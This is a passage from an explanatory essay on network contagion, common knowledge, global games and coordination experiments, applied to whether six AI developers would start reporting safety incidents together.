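No network has a limit above one half. The proof uses the number of ties between adopters and non-adopters. If *q* is more than one half, every new adopter has more ties to adopters than to non-adopters. When it adopts, its ties to existing adopters no longer count and its ties to non-adopters now do, so the total falls by at least one. A finite starting group has a finite number of these ties, so adoption stops after a finite number of steps and the practice never reaches the rest of an infinite population.

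Morris also shows that a group will never adopt a practice, even if everyone outside has, when each member has more than a share 1 − *q* of its partners inside the group. With a critical belief of 0.4, that share is 60%.

The assumption that a member treats all its partners alike fits public reporting, which goes to everyone, but not confidential sharing, where a developer can choose which rivals to tell about a failure. Confidential sharing can therefore begin between two companies that trust each other, whatever the rest are doing.

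### Experiments on networks and tipping points

Centola (2010) tested whether clustered networks help a practice spread in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*. The study recruited 1,528 people from health-interest websites into an online health community built for the experiment, where each had an anonymous profile and a set of "health buddies" with similar interests. Some participants were in clustered networks, where a person's buddies tended to be one another's buddies too, and others were in random networks with little such overlap. Participants could sign up for a health forum. According to The Journalist's Resource, they heard about it only through messages from their contacts.

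Centola found that people were much more likely to sign up when several buddies had done so, and that sign-ups spread farther and faster in the clustered networks. This is good evidence about cause because Centola chose who was connected to whom, whereas in ordinary life friends may adopt the same thing simply because they are alike.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about companies. Joining a free health forum exposes nobody to a lawsuit, and the participants were not competing. They also learned what others had done only through their buddies, whereas an AI developer can read about any competitor's disclosure in the news. The experiment supports the idea that several sources persuade better than one, but it is little help in estimating how many sources a company would need.

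*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports a later experiment on how many committed people it takes to change what a whole group does. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* describes ten groups of 20 people, whom the researchers paid for agreeing on a linguistic norm. After participants had settled on a norm, confederates working for the researchers pushed for a different one. The researchers varied the confederates' share of the group and found that minorities consistently overturned the norm once they reached a tipping point of about 25%.

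If this figure held for AI developers, two committed companies out of six would be enough, since a quarter of six is 1.5. Centola and colleagues let everyone in a group interact with everyone else, which makes their groups more like the AI industry than a sparse network would be.

However, the participants had no reason to care which convention won so long as they matched one another. Bicchieri defines a social norm as applying where interests conflict, as they do when a report may bring a lawsuit. The confederates also kept using their convention regardless of what it earned them, which would be like two developers being willing to report at a loss for as long as it took. Centola and colleagues expect the required share to vary with the setting, and in the threshold model it could vary widely. In the chain with thresholds from 0 to 5, one developer brings in everyone, while six developers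 with thresholds of 5 each would all have to start together unless some accepted a temporary loss.

### The reply in favour of long ties

In Centola and Macy's main model, someone with a threshold of two adopters never adopts after seeing only one. Real people are less consistent. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) point to studies, including some that others cite as evidence of complex contagion, in which many people adopted after contact with a single adopter. They examined what happens if people occasionally adopt below their threshold.

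In a ring of *n* people with four neighbours each, suppose each person adopts a practice once two neighbours have. Starting from two adjacent adopters, the practice takes *n*/2 rounds to reach everyone, or 500 rounds for 1,000 people. If each person keeps ties to the two nearest neighbours but the other ties are replaced with random long ones, the practice may never reach everyone under this strict rule. But if a person with just one adopting neighbour has a small chance *q* of adopting in each round, the time grows roughly in proportion to √*n*/*q*. (This *q* is different from Morris's critical belief.) In simulations with 1,000 people, the practice spread faster with long ties than in the original ring once *q* exceeded 0.0074.

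Long ties help because they can form wide bridges by chance. A cluster of adopters grows slowly along the ring until two of its long ties happen to reach the same distant person, who then has two sources and adopts. A new cluster can start there.

Eckles and colleagues found the same effect when they simulated spread on real social networks, including those of 175 Chinese villages. In their simulations, everyone with two adopting contacts adopted, and those with one had a 5% chance of adopting. The practice spread faster when a tenth of the ties were moved at random. In the villages, adding 10% more ties at random sped up the spread more than adding 25% more ties between people who already shared a contact.

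Long ties may also be stronger than Granovetter assumed. *The strength of long-range ties in population-scale social networks* (Park et al., 2018) studied 56 million Twitter users and 58 million mobile phone subscribers, and found that ties spanning long network distances were nearly as strong as those within small circles of friends.

The argument for clustered networks is no longer the settled view, since Eckles and colleagues published their work in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. *Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks* (Aiyappa, Flammini and Ahn, 2024) proposes a model in which both kinds of contagion arise from how a person's beliefs support or resist one another. If the model is right, one practice can spread through a network by simple contagion and another through the same network by complex contagion, so it is a mistake to classify whole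 networks as one kind or the other.

For developers, the important quantity is the chance that a company reports before enough of its rivals do. A leak, a court order or a new head of safety could lead to such a report. The chance is probably much lower for an embarrassing failure than for a fault in a supplier's software. It also matters more in a small industry, where a single unplanned disclosure may be enough to restart a stalled chain.

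### Models of AI developers on networks

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated networks of AI developers in which each developer either always follows safety precautions or never does. Like the laboratory race in the previous section, the model is about speed and includes no decision about disclosure.

Each developer races separately against each of its partners. A safe developer pays 1 per round and advances one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and advances further, for example one and a half steps. The two share a small market income each round in proportion to their speed, although an unsafe developer may be found out and earn nothing that round. Whoever finishes first wins a prize of 10,000, or the two split it if they tie, but an unsafe winner may cause a disaster and lose everything.

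After each round of games, a randomly chosen developer compares its total earnings with a random partner's. The more the partner has earned, the more likely the developer is to copy it.

The risk of disaster determines what kind of game this is. Suppose the race is short, so that the prize matters far more than the income along the way, and unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast. At a risk of 50%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 70%, it becomes an assurance game with a critical belief of about 0.82, so a developer needs to be very sure that its rival will act safely. At 90%, the critical belief is only about 0.18.

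Cimpeanu and colleagues compared several kinds of network of 100 to 1,024 developers. In a complete network, every developer races against every other. On a square grid, each has four partners. In scale-free networks, most developers have few partners and a handful, called hubs, have many. The grid gave nearly the same results as the complete network. Scale-free networks produced much less unsafe development in short races with a substantial risk of disaster, especially where a developer's partners were also partners with each other.

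The likely reason is that hubs take part in more races and so earn more, which leads others to copy them. A hub then gains from being copied if it is safe and loses if it is unsafe. When the researchers divided each developer's earnings by its number of partners, the benefit of scale-free networks largely disappeared.

They then made some developers always develop safely, beginning with those that had the most partners (the hubs). In short races, this sharply reduced unsafe development. In very long races, doing this to the largest hub alone was usually enough to make every developer safe. A drawback is that this also happened when the risk was so low that faster development would have been better for society.

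These results depend on developers copying whoever earns most. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that chose its best response would be unsafe on any network. AI companies watch successful rivals, but they might copy those rivals' products rather than their safety precautions.

Getting the hubs to go first is also a problem. Centola argues that well-connected people tend to adopt contentious practices late because they see so many others who have not adopted them. Granovetter cites research on public health programmes in which central figures were the first to adopt programmes that seemed safe and uncontroversial, but marginal figures were the first to adopt those that seemed risky. The explanation was that central figures had a professional reputation to protect. A large developer has a lot to lose from an embarrassing report, so it may be one of the hardest companies to convert as well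 as the most useful.

### Six companies that all watch each other

Network structure matters much less when everyone can see everyone else. Six developers that read one another's announcements form a complete network, so there are no separate groups for a bridge to connect. Cimpeanu and colleagues use this kind of network as their baseline, and it lacks the hubs that changed the results in their simulations.

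Under Morris's rule, each developer then needs two of its five rivals to be reporting if its critical belief is 0.4, and four if it is two thirds. The ceiling of one half also no longer applies. A practice with a critical belief of two thirds can't spread from a finite group through an infinite population, but it can succeed among six developers if five start together.

How confidential information spreads still depends on who is in touch with whom. In July 2026, news of the faulty test environment went to Irregular's clients. A company that used a different evaluator might have heard about it later, or only when somebody published it. Developers may also give some rivals more weight than others, as people in Granovetter's crowd did with their friends. If a developer has a threshold of 3 but counts its closest competitor twice, that competitor and one other company are enough to convince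 it.

Bridges matter again for developers beyond the six. If four developers outside the Frontier Model Forum each pay attention to the other three and to one Forum member, each sees at most a quarter of its partners reporting when only Forum members report. With a critical belief of 0.4, that is too few for any of them to join. If each paid attention to three Forum members instead of one, and all of those members reported, half of its partners would be reporting and all four would join. A single friendly contact inside the Forum might therefore pass on warnings to xAI or the Chinese developers without making them any more willing to report.

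The larger network models may describe how practices spread among these companies' employees better than how they spread among the companies themselves. A few executives can decide to publish, but a habit of recording near misses has to spread through many teams, some of which rarely talk to one another. Long ties and wide bridges could matter a great deal to the spread of such a habit.

Some practices may need more adopters than others before other companies follow. Searching one's own test records takes little effort and is private, which may be why a single disclosure was enough to prompt Anthropic's search, while publishing the results is riskier. But six companies provide at most six adoption dates for any practice, which is too few to estimate these thresholds with confidence. Companies may also act at about the same time because they face the same law or questions from the same journalist,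 without influencing one another.

Even a developer that sees every report its rivals publish can't see their thresholds. In the stalled chain from the previous section, the two developers with a threshold of 2 could bring in the rest by starting together, but each can observe only that the other hasn't published.

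## Why common knowledge can decide whether firms move together

In the stalled chain, one developer already reports, and two others, B and C, would each join if they saw two companies reporting. Suppose B and C each learn privately that the other is willing. Both may still not report, because B doesn't know whether C has learned that B is willing, and C has the same doubt about B.

### What an announcement adds

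Let *E* be a fact, such as "B and C will each report if the other does". Write K¹(*E*) for "everyone knows *E*", K²(*E*) for "everyone knows K¹(*E*)", and so on. *E* is mutual knowledge if K¹(*E*) is true, and common knowledge if every statement in this endless series is true.

The philosopher David Lewis, who gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in his book *Convention* (1969), explained how people can have it without thinking through an endless series of thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he started from a public event, such as a joint press conference. Everyone has reason to believe that it happened, and can infer from it both *E* and that the others have reason to believe it happened too. If people also know that they share the same background information and standards of reasoning, the rest of the series follows logically.

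In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann gave a mathematical definition of common knowledge that provides a simple check. Two possible situations are connected if somebody can't tell them apart. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every situation that you can reach from the actual one along these connections.

For example, suppose B will email C if it is willing to report, but emails sometimes get lost. If the email arrives, both companies know that B is willing. But B doesn't know that it arrived, and if it had been lost, C wouldn't know whether B was willing. B therefore can't be sure that C knows, so B's willingness isn't common knowledge. If B tells C at a meeting instead, neither has to worry that the message got lost.

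An announcement can change what people do even if they all already knew what it says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a puzzle in which several people eat barbecued ribs. Suppose there are three diners, and two of them, Cathy and Mark, get sauce on their faces. Each diner can see the others' faces but not their own, so all three know that somebody is messy. The cook announces this, then keeps ringing a bell until every messy diner has wiped their face. Nobody moves at the first ring. Cathy realises that if her own face were clean, Mark would have seen no messy faces and wiped his own. Mark reasons the same way about her, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. Without the announcement, Cathy could not have inferred anything from Mark's hesitation.

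### Four developers and four partnerships

Partnerships can also create common knowledge without any announcement, depending on which firms are connected to which. Chwe (1999), in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, shows this with people deciding whether to join a revolt, and the example also applies to developers.

Suppose A, B, C and D each have a threshold of 2, so reporting benefits them only if at least three of them do it. Each developer shares its threshold only with its partners, and everyone knows who is partnered with whom. A developer reports only if it is certain that enough others will. If both silence and reporting would be stable, Chwe assumes that the group chooses reporting.

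In the first case, the partnerships form a square: A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A. A knows that B and D are willing, which would be enough. But A doesn't know C's threshold, and C might be a company that would never report. If so, B would know that C wouldn't report and wouldn't know whether D was willing, so B would stay silent. D would stay silent for the same reason. A therefore can't rely on either partner and stays silent too. The same is true of the others, so nobody reports, although each of the four knows that enough companies are willing.

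If A partners with C instead of D, there are still four partnerships, but A, B and C all deal with one another. Each knows the other two's thresholds, knows that they know its own, and so on. All three therefore report. D knows only C's threshold and does not report at first. If the reports are public, D then sees three companies reporting and can join by ordinary contagion.

A closed group, in which every member deals with every other, can therefore achieve what a chain of partners can't. In the previous section's rings of six developers, if each developer has only two partners, there is no closed group of three, so nobody with a threshold of 2 reports. If each has four partners, every three neighbours form a closed group, and all six can report at once without anyone having to report at a loss first.

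Suppose instead that each developer has a threshold of 3 in the ring where everyone has four partners. They then need a closed group of four, but none exists, because any four of the six developers include two on opposite sides of the ring, who are not partners. Nobody reports, even though every developer knows that it and four others are willing. Adding three partnerships to join the opposite pairs would let all six report.

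Partners could also pass on what they know. In a version of Chwe's model where news travels one tie further in each period, the developers in the square start reporting in the second period, because by then they all know one another's thresholds. But AI developers may have promised not to pass on what a partner told them. Chwe also found that ties between close friends work better when thresholds are low, because small closed groups form quickly. Weak ties work better when thresholds are high, because they help large groups form sooner.

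All of this assumes that partners are honest about their thresholds. A developer that hopes to read its rivals' reports without publishing its own has a reason to pretend that it is willing to publish.

### Why more confirmations may not help

Companies that can't meet might try to reassure each other by confirming each message they receive. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that this can fail however many confirmations arrive. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, illustrate the problem with two generals planning an attack. The same problem arises for two developers who each gain 3 if both report, while a lone reporter loses 6. As in the earlier two-developer game, each should report only if it is at least two thirds sure that the other will.

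Suppose there is a 50% chance that a regulator will protect companies that report, and only A finds out whether it will. Without protection, any company that reports loses 6. If the regulator will protect them, A's computer sends B a message, B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

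1. If there is no protection, A stays silent.
2. If B receives no message, either there is no protection (a 50% chance at the outset) or A's message got lost (5%). B is about 91% sure that there is no protection, so it stays silent.
3. Suppose there is protection, but A receives no confirmation. Either A's message got lost (10%) or B's confirmation did (90% × 10% = 9%). The chance that B got the message is 9/19, or about 47%. Since B stays silent if it didn't, A can be at most 47% sure that B will report. A needs two thirds, so it stays silent.
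4. Suppose B received the message and confirmed it, but heard nothing more. By the same calculation, there is a 47% chance that A got the confirmation. A stays silent if it didn't, so B stays silent too.

The same argument applies to any number of messages. Whoever sent the last one can't tell whether it or the reply got lost, and the message is always slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply. Better technology doesn't help, because if only 1% of messages get lost, the computers exchange about 100 messages on average instead of 10, but each company is still less than 50% sure that its last message arrived.

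The problem arises because each company is free to change its mind. Morris and Shin point out that generals who simply followed orders could attack after one message and would nearly always succeed. When there was protection, two developers that had bound themselves to report after one message would both report 90% of the time, and A would gain an average of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 6 = 2.1.

Real people would probably not behave like the companies in the model. Rubinstein thought it natural to expect someone to act after 17 messages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Harvey Lederman attributes the mismatch to the assumption that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. If one player thinks it likely enough that the other would act even against its own interest, they can coordinate after a few messages. An executive may well think this about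 a rival whose staff care deeply about safety.

The difficulty remains with more companies. *Faulty Communication* shows that coordination can still fail when players hold public meetings but never all meet together. Six developers that met in overlapping groups of three might therefore coordinate less well than if all six met once.

### How much confidence is enough

Companies rarely have perfect common knowledge, but something weaker is often enough. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces knowledge with belief of a given strength. A fact is *common p-belief* if everyone is at least *p* sure of it, everyone is at least *p* sure that all the others are too, and so on without end.

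A shortcut for checking this is to find an event much like Lewis's public event. Whenever it happens, it makes everyone at least *p* sure that it has happened and at least *p* sure of the fact in question. If such an event has happened, the fact is common *p*-belief. In the two-developer game, both companies can then report if *p* is at least the critical belief.

If the companies in the email example turn off the automatic confirmations, A sends one message and expects no reply. If the message arrives, B knows that it did, and A is 90% sure. The protection is then common 0.9-belief, which is above the critical belief of two thirds, so both can report. With confirmations, a missing reply makes A doubt that its message arrived, and *p* can't exceed 0.47, which is too low for both to report.

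| How A tells B about the protection | Highest *p* for common *p*-belief | A lone reporter loses 2 (critical belief 0.4) | A lone reporter loses 6 (critical belief 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails with automatic confirmations | 0.47 | Both can report | Both stay silent |
| One email without a reply | 0.9 | Both can report | Both can report |
| A meeting | Close to 1 | Both can report | Both can report |

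Even where both companies can report, it is also stable for both to stay silent. Common *p*-belief makes it possible for companies to move together, but they still have to expect each other to.

Partial information can also hinder coordination in larger groups. *A Model of Protests, Revolution, and Information* (Barberà and Jackson, 2016) models a population considering a revolt and finds that people may manage to revolt when they know very little about each other or a lot. If each learns only whether a few others are willing, a revolt can become impossible. A few private calls between safety teams might therefore discourage firms from starting together.

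The number of options companies have also matters. Morris and Shin describe a game in which players choose from a continuous range of actions and want to match one another, and the best action for everyone depends on circumstances. Even if the circumstances are common *p*-belief with *p* very close to 1, the only stable outcome is for players to follow a fixed convention regardless of the circumstances. Developers might similarly find it easier to agree on one deadline for all incident reports than on a deadline that varies with the seriousness of the incident.

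### When each company makes its own estimate

Even if no message gets lost, companies may disagree slightly about the costs of reporting. Economists study this kind of problem with *global games*, which Carlsson and van Damme introduced in 1993 and Morris and Shin later developed. In a global game, each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs. This uncertainty can leave only one stable outcome in a game that would otherwise have two.

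Suppose that every report adds a cost *x*, such as a fine, to the game in which a lone reporter loses 6 and both developers gain 3 if they report together. A negative *x* is a benefit. Each developer's lawyers estimate *x* with a small error. If *x* is above 3, reporting isn't worthwhile even if the rival reports.

Now take a developer whose estimate is just below 3. It thinks there is about a 50% chance that its rival's estimate is higher than its own, in which case the rival may well stay silent. With even odds that the rival reports, reporting is worth

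½ × 3 − ½ × 6 − *x* = −1.5 − *x*,

which is negative, so this developer stays silent too. A developer with a slightly lower estimate then has to worry about a rival like this one, and the argument works its way down until *x* reaches −1.5. From the other direction, a developer that expects a reward of more than 6 will report even if it is alone, and the argument works its way up to the same point. Developers therefore report only if they expect a reward of at least 1.5. If *x* is about zero, both stay silent, although both would gain by reporting together.

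If a lone reporter loses only 2, the same calculation gives 0.5 − *x*. Developers then report as long as *x* is below 0.5, including when it is about zero. In general, players in a global game settle on the less risky choice, meaning the one that is better if the rival is equally likely to report or stay silent. Two developers therefore report if the critical belief is below one half and stay silent if it is above.

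The same reasoning extends to six identical developers. A developer whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off is equally likely to hold any rank among the six, so it expects 2.5 of its five rivals to report. In the earlier model where only reporting developers share in the lessons, all six would report if their threshold were 2 or less, and none would if it were 4 or 5. With a threshold of 3, the outcome depends on the exact payoffs.

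One half was also the upper limit for contagion through an infinite population in Morris's model. A practice with a critical belief of 0.4 can therefore sometimes spread, or start, without common knowledge, while one with a critical belief of two thirds needs more help, such as a public ruling that gives every company the same figure for *x*. Both outcomes would then be stable again, and the companies could agree openly to report.

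The pattern of ties also matters. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026) models players who each receive a private signal about whether conditions are good. They share their signals with everyone within a certain distance on the network, then choose between a safe and a risky action. The risky action benefits a player only if conditions are good and all of that player's neighbours take it too.

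When players on an infinite line share signals over longer distances, they become almost certain about the conditions, but they all still play safe if the critical belief is high enough. If each signal is right 60% of the time, a critical belief of two thirds is high enough. Each player's next neighbour sees one signal that the player doesn't, and it may be bad. That neighbour has the same worry about the next player, and so on down the line. On a large two-dimensional grid, neighbours see many signals that a player doesn't, but the average of many signals is predictable, so everyone can take the risky action. The results are for infinite networks, but they give another reason to doubt that a chain of partners can replace a group.

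### Copying others or working out what they know

Executives are unlikely to work through arguments this long. Liddell and DeDeo (2015), in *Common Knowledge on Networks*, compare three simpler rules for deciding whether to join in:

- Under the *contagion* rule, a developer reports if enough of its partners reported in the previous round.
- Under the *egoist* rule, it reports if enough of its partners are willing, and it assumes that they know everything it knows.
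- Under the *common-knowledge* rule, it reports only if it belongs to a large enough closed group of willing developers.

Suppose developer A has a threshold of 2 and three willing partners who don't deal with each other. Two of them reported last time. A reports under the contagion rule because it saw two reports, and under the egoist rule because it knows of three willing partners. Under the common-knowledge rule, A does not report, because its partners don't know about one another.

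The egoist rule is risky. An executive who hears privately that every rival is willing, and assumes the rivals have heard the same, may publish a report and find that nobody else has. The common-knowledge rule avoids this risk and doesn't require endless reasoning. Liddell and DeDeo point out that a developer can follow it by assuming its partners are egoists and asking what each of them can see.

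The simulations used networks of 100 people, with settings chosen so that people joined in about equally often under each rule. In one version people became less keen after taking part, as hunters might after a hunt, and in the other they became keener, as with a fad. Under the common-knowledge rule, people joined in much more often if their contacts also knew one another, but this made almost no difference under the other two rules. Participation was also more unequal under the common-knowledge and egoist rules than under contagion, which reached nearly everyone at similar rates.

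Liddell and DeDeo suggest treating a closed group of early adopters as a sign of common knowledge in real networks. But in Centola's experiment with an online health community, clustered ties also helped a practice spread when people saw only what their contacts had done. The results may differ because people in the simulation had a 5% chance of joining by accident under the contagion rule, and Eckles and colleagues found that this kind of noise favours long ties over clustered ones. A closed group of early adopters is therefore weak evidence for common knowledge unless you also know what its members had seen before they acted.

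### When one firm after another can do the job

Developers can avoid much of this guesswork if they can see what their rivals have already done. *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) shows how the two routes can work together. The smallest networks that let everyone coordinate sort people into stages, from initial adopters to late adopters. People need common knowledge within their own stage but only information about earlier stages.

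In the chain with thresholds from 0 to 5, developers adopt the norm one at a time, so contagion is enough. In the stalled chain, with thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the two developers with a threshold of 2 must adopt together, and only they need common knowledge. If all six developers have a threshold of 3, at least four must adopt together at the first stage.

Without this common knowledge, a developer could still go first and wait for the others to follow. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much it loses while it waits and whether it can stop. Suppose B reports alone for three months before C decides whether to join. If C joins, B gains 3 in each of the next four quarters. If C doesn't, B loses nothing more if it can stop reporting, but otherwise it loses the same amount again in each of those quarters.

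| How sure B must be that C will join | A lone reporter loses 2 per quarter | A lone reporter loses 6 per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Both decide at once, for one quarter | 40% | 67% |
| B goes first and can stop | 17% | 50% |
| B goes first and can't stop | 50% | 83% |

For example, if B loses 2 in the first quarter and can then stop, a chance *f* that C joins is worth 12*f*, so *f* must be at least one sixth for going first to be worthwhile. Going first therefore takes much less confidence than deciding simultaneously if B can change its mind, but more if it can't. C must also be able to see that B is reporting. Then C doesn't have to guess what B will do, and B only has to judge whether C would rather join than stay silent.

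Going first is harder when more developers have to follow. If every developer has a threshold of 3, the first one needs three others to follow before reporting is worthwhile. If each step has an 80% chance of succeeding, the chance that all three succeed is only 51%. If four developers announce together that they will start on the same day, and believe each other, none of them has to report alone.

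An easy action can also be weak evidence of commitment. Barberà and Jackson argue that mass protests can prepare the way for a revolution because protesting is hard, so protests show how many people are really willing to take part. Easier signals, such as posts on social media, may not show this. Similarly, a developer that publishes a harmless report about a supplier's software gives its rivals little evidence that it would publish an embarrassing report about its own model.

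Firms can therefore adopt a practice one after another, without common knowledge, when rivals can see the practice, a lone adopter loses little, and the adopter can stop if nobody follows. Publishing checks for a shared testing tool probably meets all three conditions. Rivals can also see when a firm publishes failures that could lead to lawsuits, but doing so may be expensive, and the firm can't take back an admission once a victim's lawyers have read it. Developers would probably have to start that practice together, and even then it would last only if each preferred reporting to staying silent while the others reported.

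## Experiments on public and private knowledge

In most experiments on common knowledge, people can take an opportunity that benefits them only if others take it too, and researchers vary what each person knows about the others' knowledge. In some experiments, people coordinate much better after a public announcement than after private messages, but in others private messages work about as well or even better.

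### How people react to public events

In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014), participants played a butcher and a baker. Each could earn a safe amount by working alone, or more by working together if the other also chose to. Some participants learned about the opportunity to work together from a private message, and some got private messages that also told them something about what their partner knew. Others heard a public announcement, which made the opportunity common knowledge.

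All participants learned the same fact about the opportunity, so any difference in their choices had to come from what they knew about their partner. They tried to work together more often after the public announcement. Thomas and colleagues concluded that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category.

*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) points out two complications in this research. Participants had trouble telling different depths of shared knowledge apart, and in the butcher and baker game their efforts to coordinate did not depend on the payoffs. The second finding fits poorly with the idea that safety norms spread differently depending on what a developer gains or loses by moving first.

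A more recent experiment tested whether people infer common knowledge from public events or just feel an urge to join in. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, showed 57 people cartoons of two security guards, Sally and Edward, in a library where a student spills coffee. In one version, the guards see the spill and see each other watching it. In another, bookshelves hide them from each other. Two more versions fall in between, and in one of these each guard secretly sees the other looking at the spill.

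The researchers then showed participants a sentence of the form "Sally knows that I'm aware that she realises...", with 18 layers of knowledge. They asked whether Edward would be justified in believing the sentence however long it got, since nobody can follow one like it. When the guards had watched the spill together, 89.5% of participants agreed that he would. When the guards couldn't see each other, 17.5% wrongly agreed. An earlier study with written stories and 60 participants found a smaller gap, with 63.3% agreeing after a public event and 23.3% when only one character knew that the other had seen it.

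These studies show that people make the inference fairly naturally, and that some also make it when they shouldn't. Experts make similar mistakes. De Freitas and colleagues admit that two of the three of them miscounted the layers of knowledge in one of their own stories until the third noticed. The studies measured judgements about fictional characters, so they don't show what people would do with their own money.

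The psychologist Steven Pinker, who worked on both projects, argues more broadly in his 2025 book *When Everyone Knows that Everyone Knows...* that common knowledge helps to explain political power, financial bubbles and much of private life. In his view, blunt statements create common knowledge, while hints and euphemisms do not. This could matter for AI developers, whose lawyers may prefer hints. If a safety executive tells a rival "we'd be sympathetic to more openness", both may understand what she means, but neither can be sure that the other took it as an offer.

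Pinker also accepts that people can often coordinate without literal common knowledge. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, he explained that they may settle on a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. Developers that had never discussed a deadline might, for example, all choose the start of the year.

### When private messages work better

In *You Better Play 7*, Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012) found that private messages helped people coordinate more than a public announcement did, although they had expected the reverse. Ninety students in Rome played 13 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each. Both partners picked a number from 1 to 7. If both picked 7, each earned 13 points, the highest possible payoff. Picking 1 guaranteed 7 points, whereas a player who picked 7 earned only 1 point if the partner picked 1.

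After three rounds, the researchers advised most of the students to pick 7, in one of three ways:

| How students got the advice | Students | Pairs that both picked 7 in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 16 | 13.8% |
| Privately, on each student's own screen | 30 | 27.3% |
| On screen, then sent to the partner, who confirmed reading it | 26 | 52% |
| Read aloud to the whole room | 18 | 28.8% |

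Private advice worked about as well as a public announcement, and confirmed messages worked much better than either. Repetition could explain the confirmed messages' advantage over the announcement, because students saw the messages in every round but heard the announcement only once. However, the gap had already appeared in the first round after the advice, when 80% of students with confirmed messages picked 7, compared with 60% of those who had heard the announcement.

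The messages probably also seemed more personal than the announcement, which only told students what the experimenter recommended. Each student saw the partner "sending" the advice, which looks like a statement of intent, even though the software required everyone to click "send". The result for the public announcement is also uncertain, because the announcement was tested in just two sessions and students in the same session influenced one another. One unusually cautious session could have lowered the result a lot.

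Devetag and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which Chaudhuri and colleagues (2009) had large groups play a similar game with advice from previous players. Groups reached the best outcome when the experimenters read the advice aloud, but the worst when every player got the same advice in writing and knew that the others had it too. In principle, both methods create common knowledge, but a player can doubt whether the others have read the written advice.

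### A game about attacking a currency

Traders can force a central bank to devalue its currency only if enough of them sell it. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, turned this situation into a game and found only small differences in behavior between players with public information and players with private information. An earlier version of their paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes 25 sessions with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona.

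Students played in groups of 15. In each decision, they could take a safe payment of 20 or 50 points or try for a prize of 10 to 90 points. Those who tried got the prize only if enough people did, and larger prizes required fewer people. Everyone saw the size of the prize in the public sessions, while in the private sessions each student saw a separate estimate that could be wrong by up to 10 points.

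This experiment tests the global games theory from the previous section, in which slightly different private estimates leave only one stable outcome. Groups with public information started to succeed at prizes only about 2.5 points lower than groups with private information, although the theory suggests that the type of information could matter a great deal. The groups with public information also settled on a shared cut-off faster and earned more. Heinemann and colleagues mention another experiment, by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, in which the type of information made no significant difference and players settled on the cautious choice in both cases.

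The safe payment had a much larger effect. In the sessions where winning the prize required more people, increasing the safe payment from 20 to 50 points raised the cut-off by about 12 points when information was public. Some of this rise is automatic, because a player has no reason to give up a safe 50 points to try for 40. But the result suggests that payoffs can matter more than whether information is public, unlike in the butcher and baker game.

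Some groups also took much more risk than the theory predicts. When players had private estimates, the safe payment was 50 points and seven of the 15 players had to try for the prize, these groups started to succeed at a prize of about 55 points. In theory, players should have waited until the prize was about 66. A player who gives up 50 points for a chance at 55 must be about 91% sure that enough others will do the same. With a safe payment of 20, the groups' behaviour was close to the prediction.

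The order of the games also mattered. Groups that began with the safe payment of 50 took more risk when it later fell to 20 than groups that began with 20. As one possible explanation, Heinemann and colleagues suggest that these groups had already seen one another succeed at prizes that required fewer people. Similarly, developers who have managed to share reports about faulty test software might become more willing to report embarrassing failures together. But a student in Frankfurt lost at most 13 euro cents on a failed attempt at the prize, and risks are easier to take when the stakes are that small.

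### Mistaking shared knowledge for common knowledge

Rubinstein's electronic mail game predicts that two players will never coordinate, however many confirmations they exchange. Bolander and colleagues built a game that has the same structure but doesn't require players to send messages.

Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time and must go to either the canteen or the office. They would most like to meet in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later has to go to the office. The worst outcome is for them to end up in different places.

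If you arrive at 8:50, your colleague may arrive at 9:00 and go to the office, so the canteen is risky. If you arrive at 8:40, your colleague may arrive at 8:50 and decide that the canteen is too risky. The same reasoning applies at every earlier arrival time, so the only completely safe plan is for both of you always to go to the office. Arriving ten minutes earlier, like one more confirmed email, adds one level of shared knowledge that there is time for coffee, but it never produces common knowledge.

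In the main experiment, 680 online participants started with $10 each and played up to ten rounds in pairs. Players who went to the same place could lose as little as a cent or two per round. If they went to different places, a player could lose as much as $9.21, depending on how confident that player claimed to be. A pair that always went to the office with full confidence would have kept $9.80 each. Participants kept $2.36 on average, and only 46 of the 340 pairs got through all ten rounds with money left. A second group, of 122 students, played up to 30 rounds without real money and made similar choices.

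People went to the canteen about 90% of the time when they arrived at 8:40 and about half the time when they arrived at 8:50. When asked what arrival time would be safe if they could agree on one in advance, fewer than 4% correctly answered that no time would be safe. 89% thought that if they arrived at 8:10, it would be common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00. Some may have been using "common knowledge" in its everyday sense, but their choices suggest that they did think the canteen was safe.

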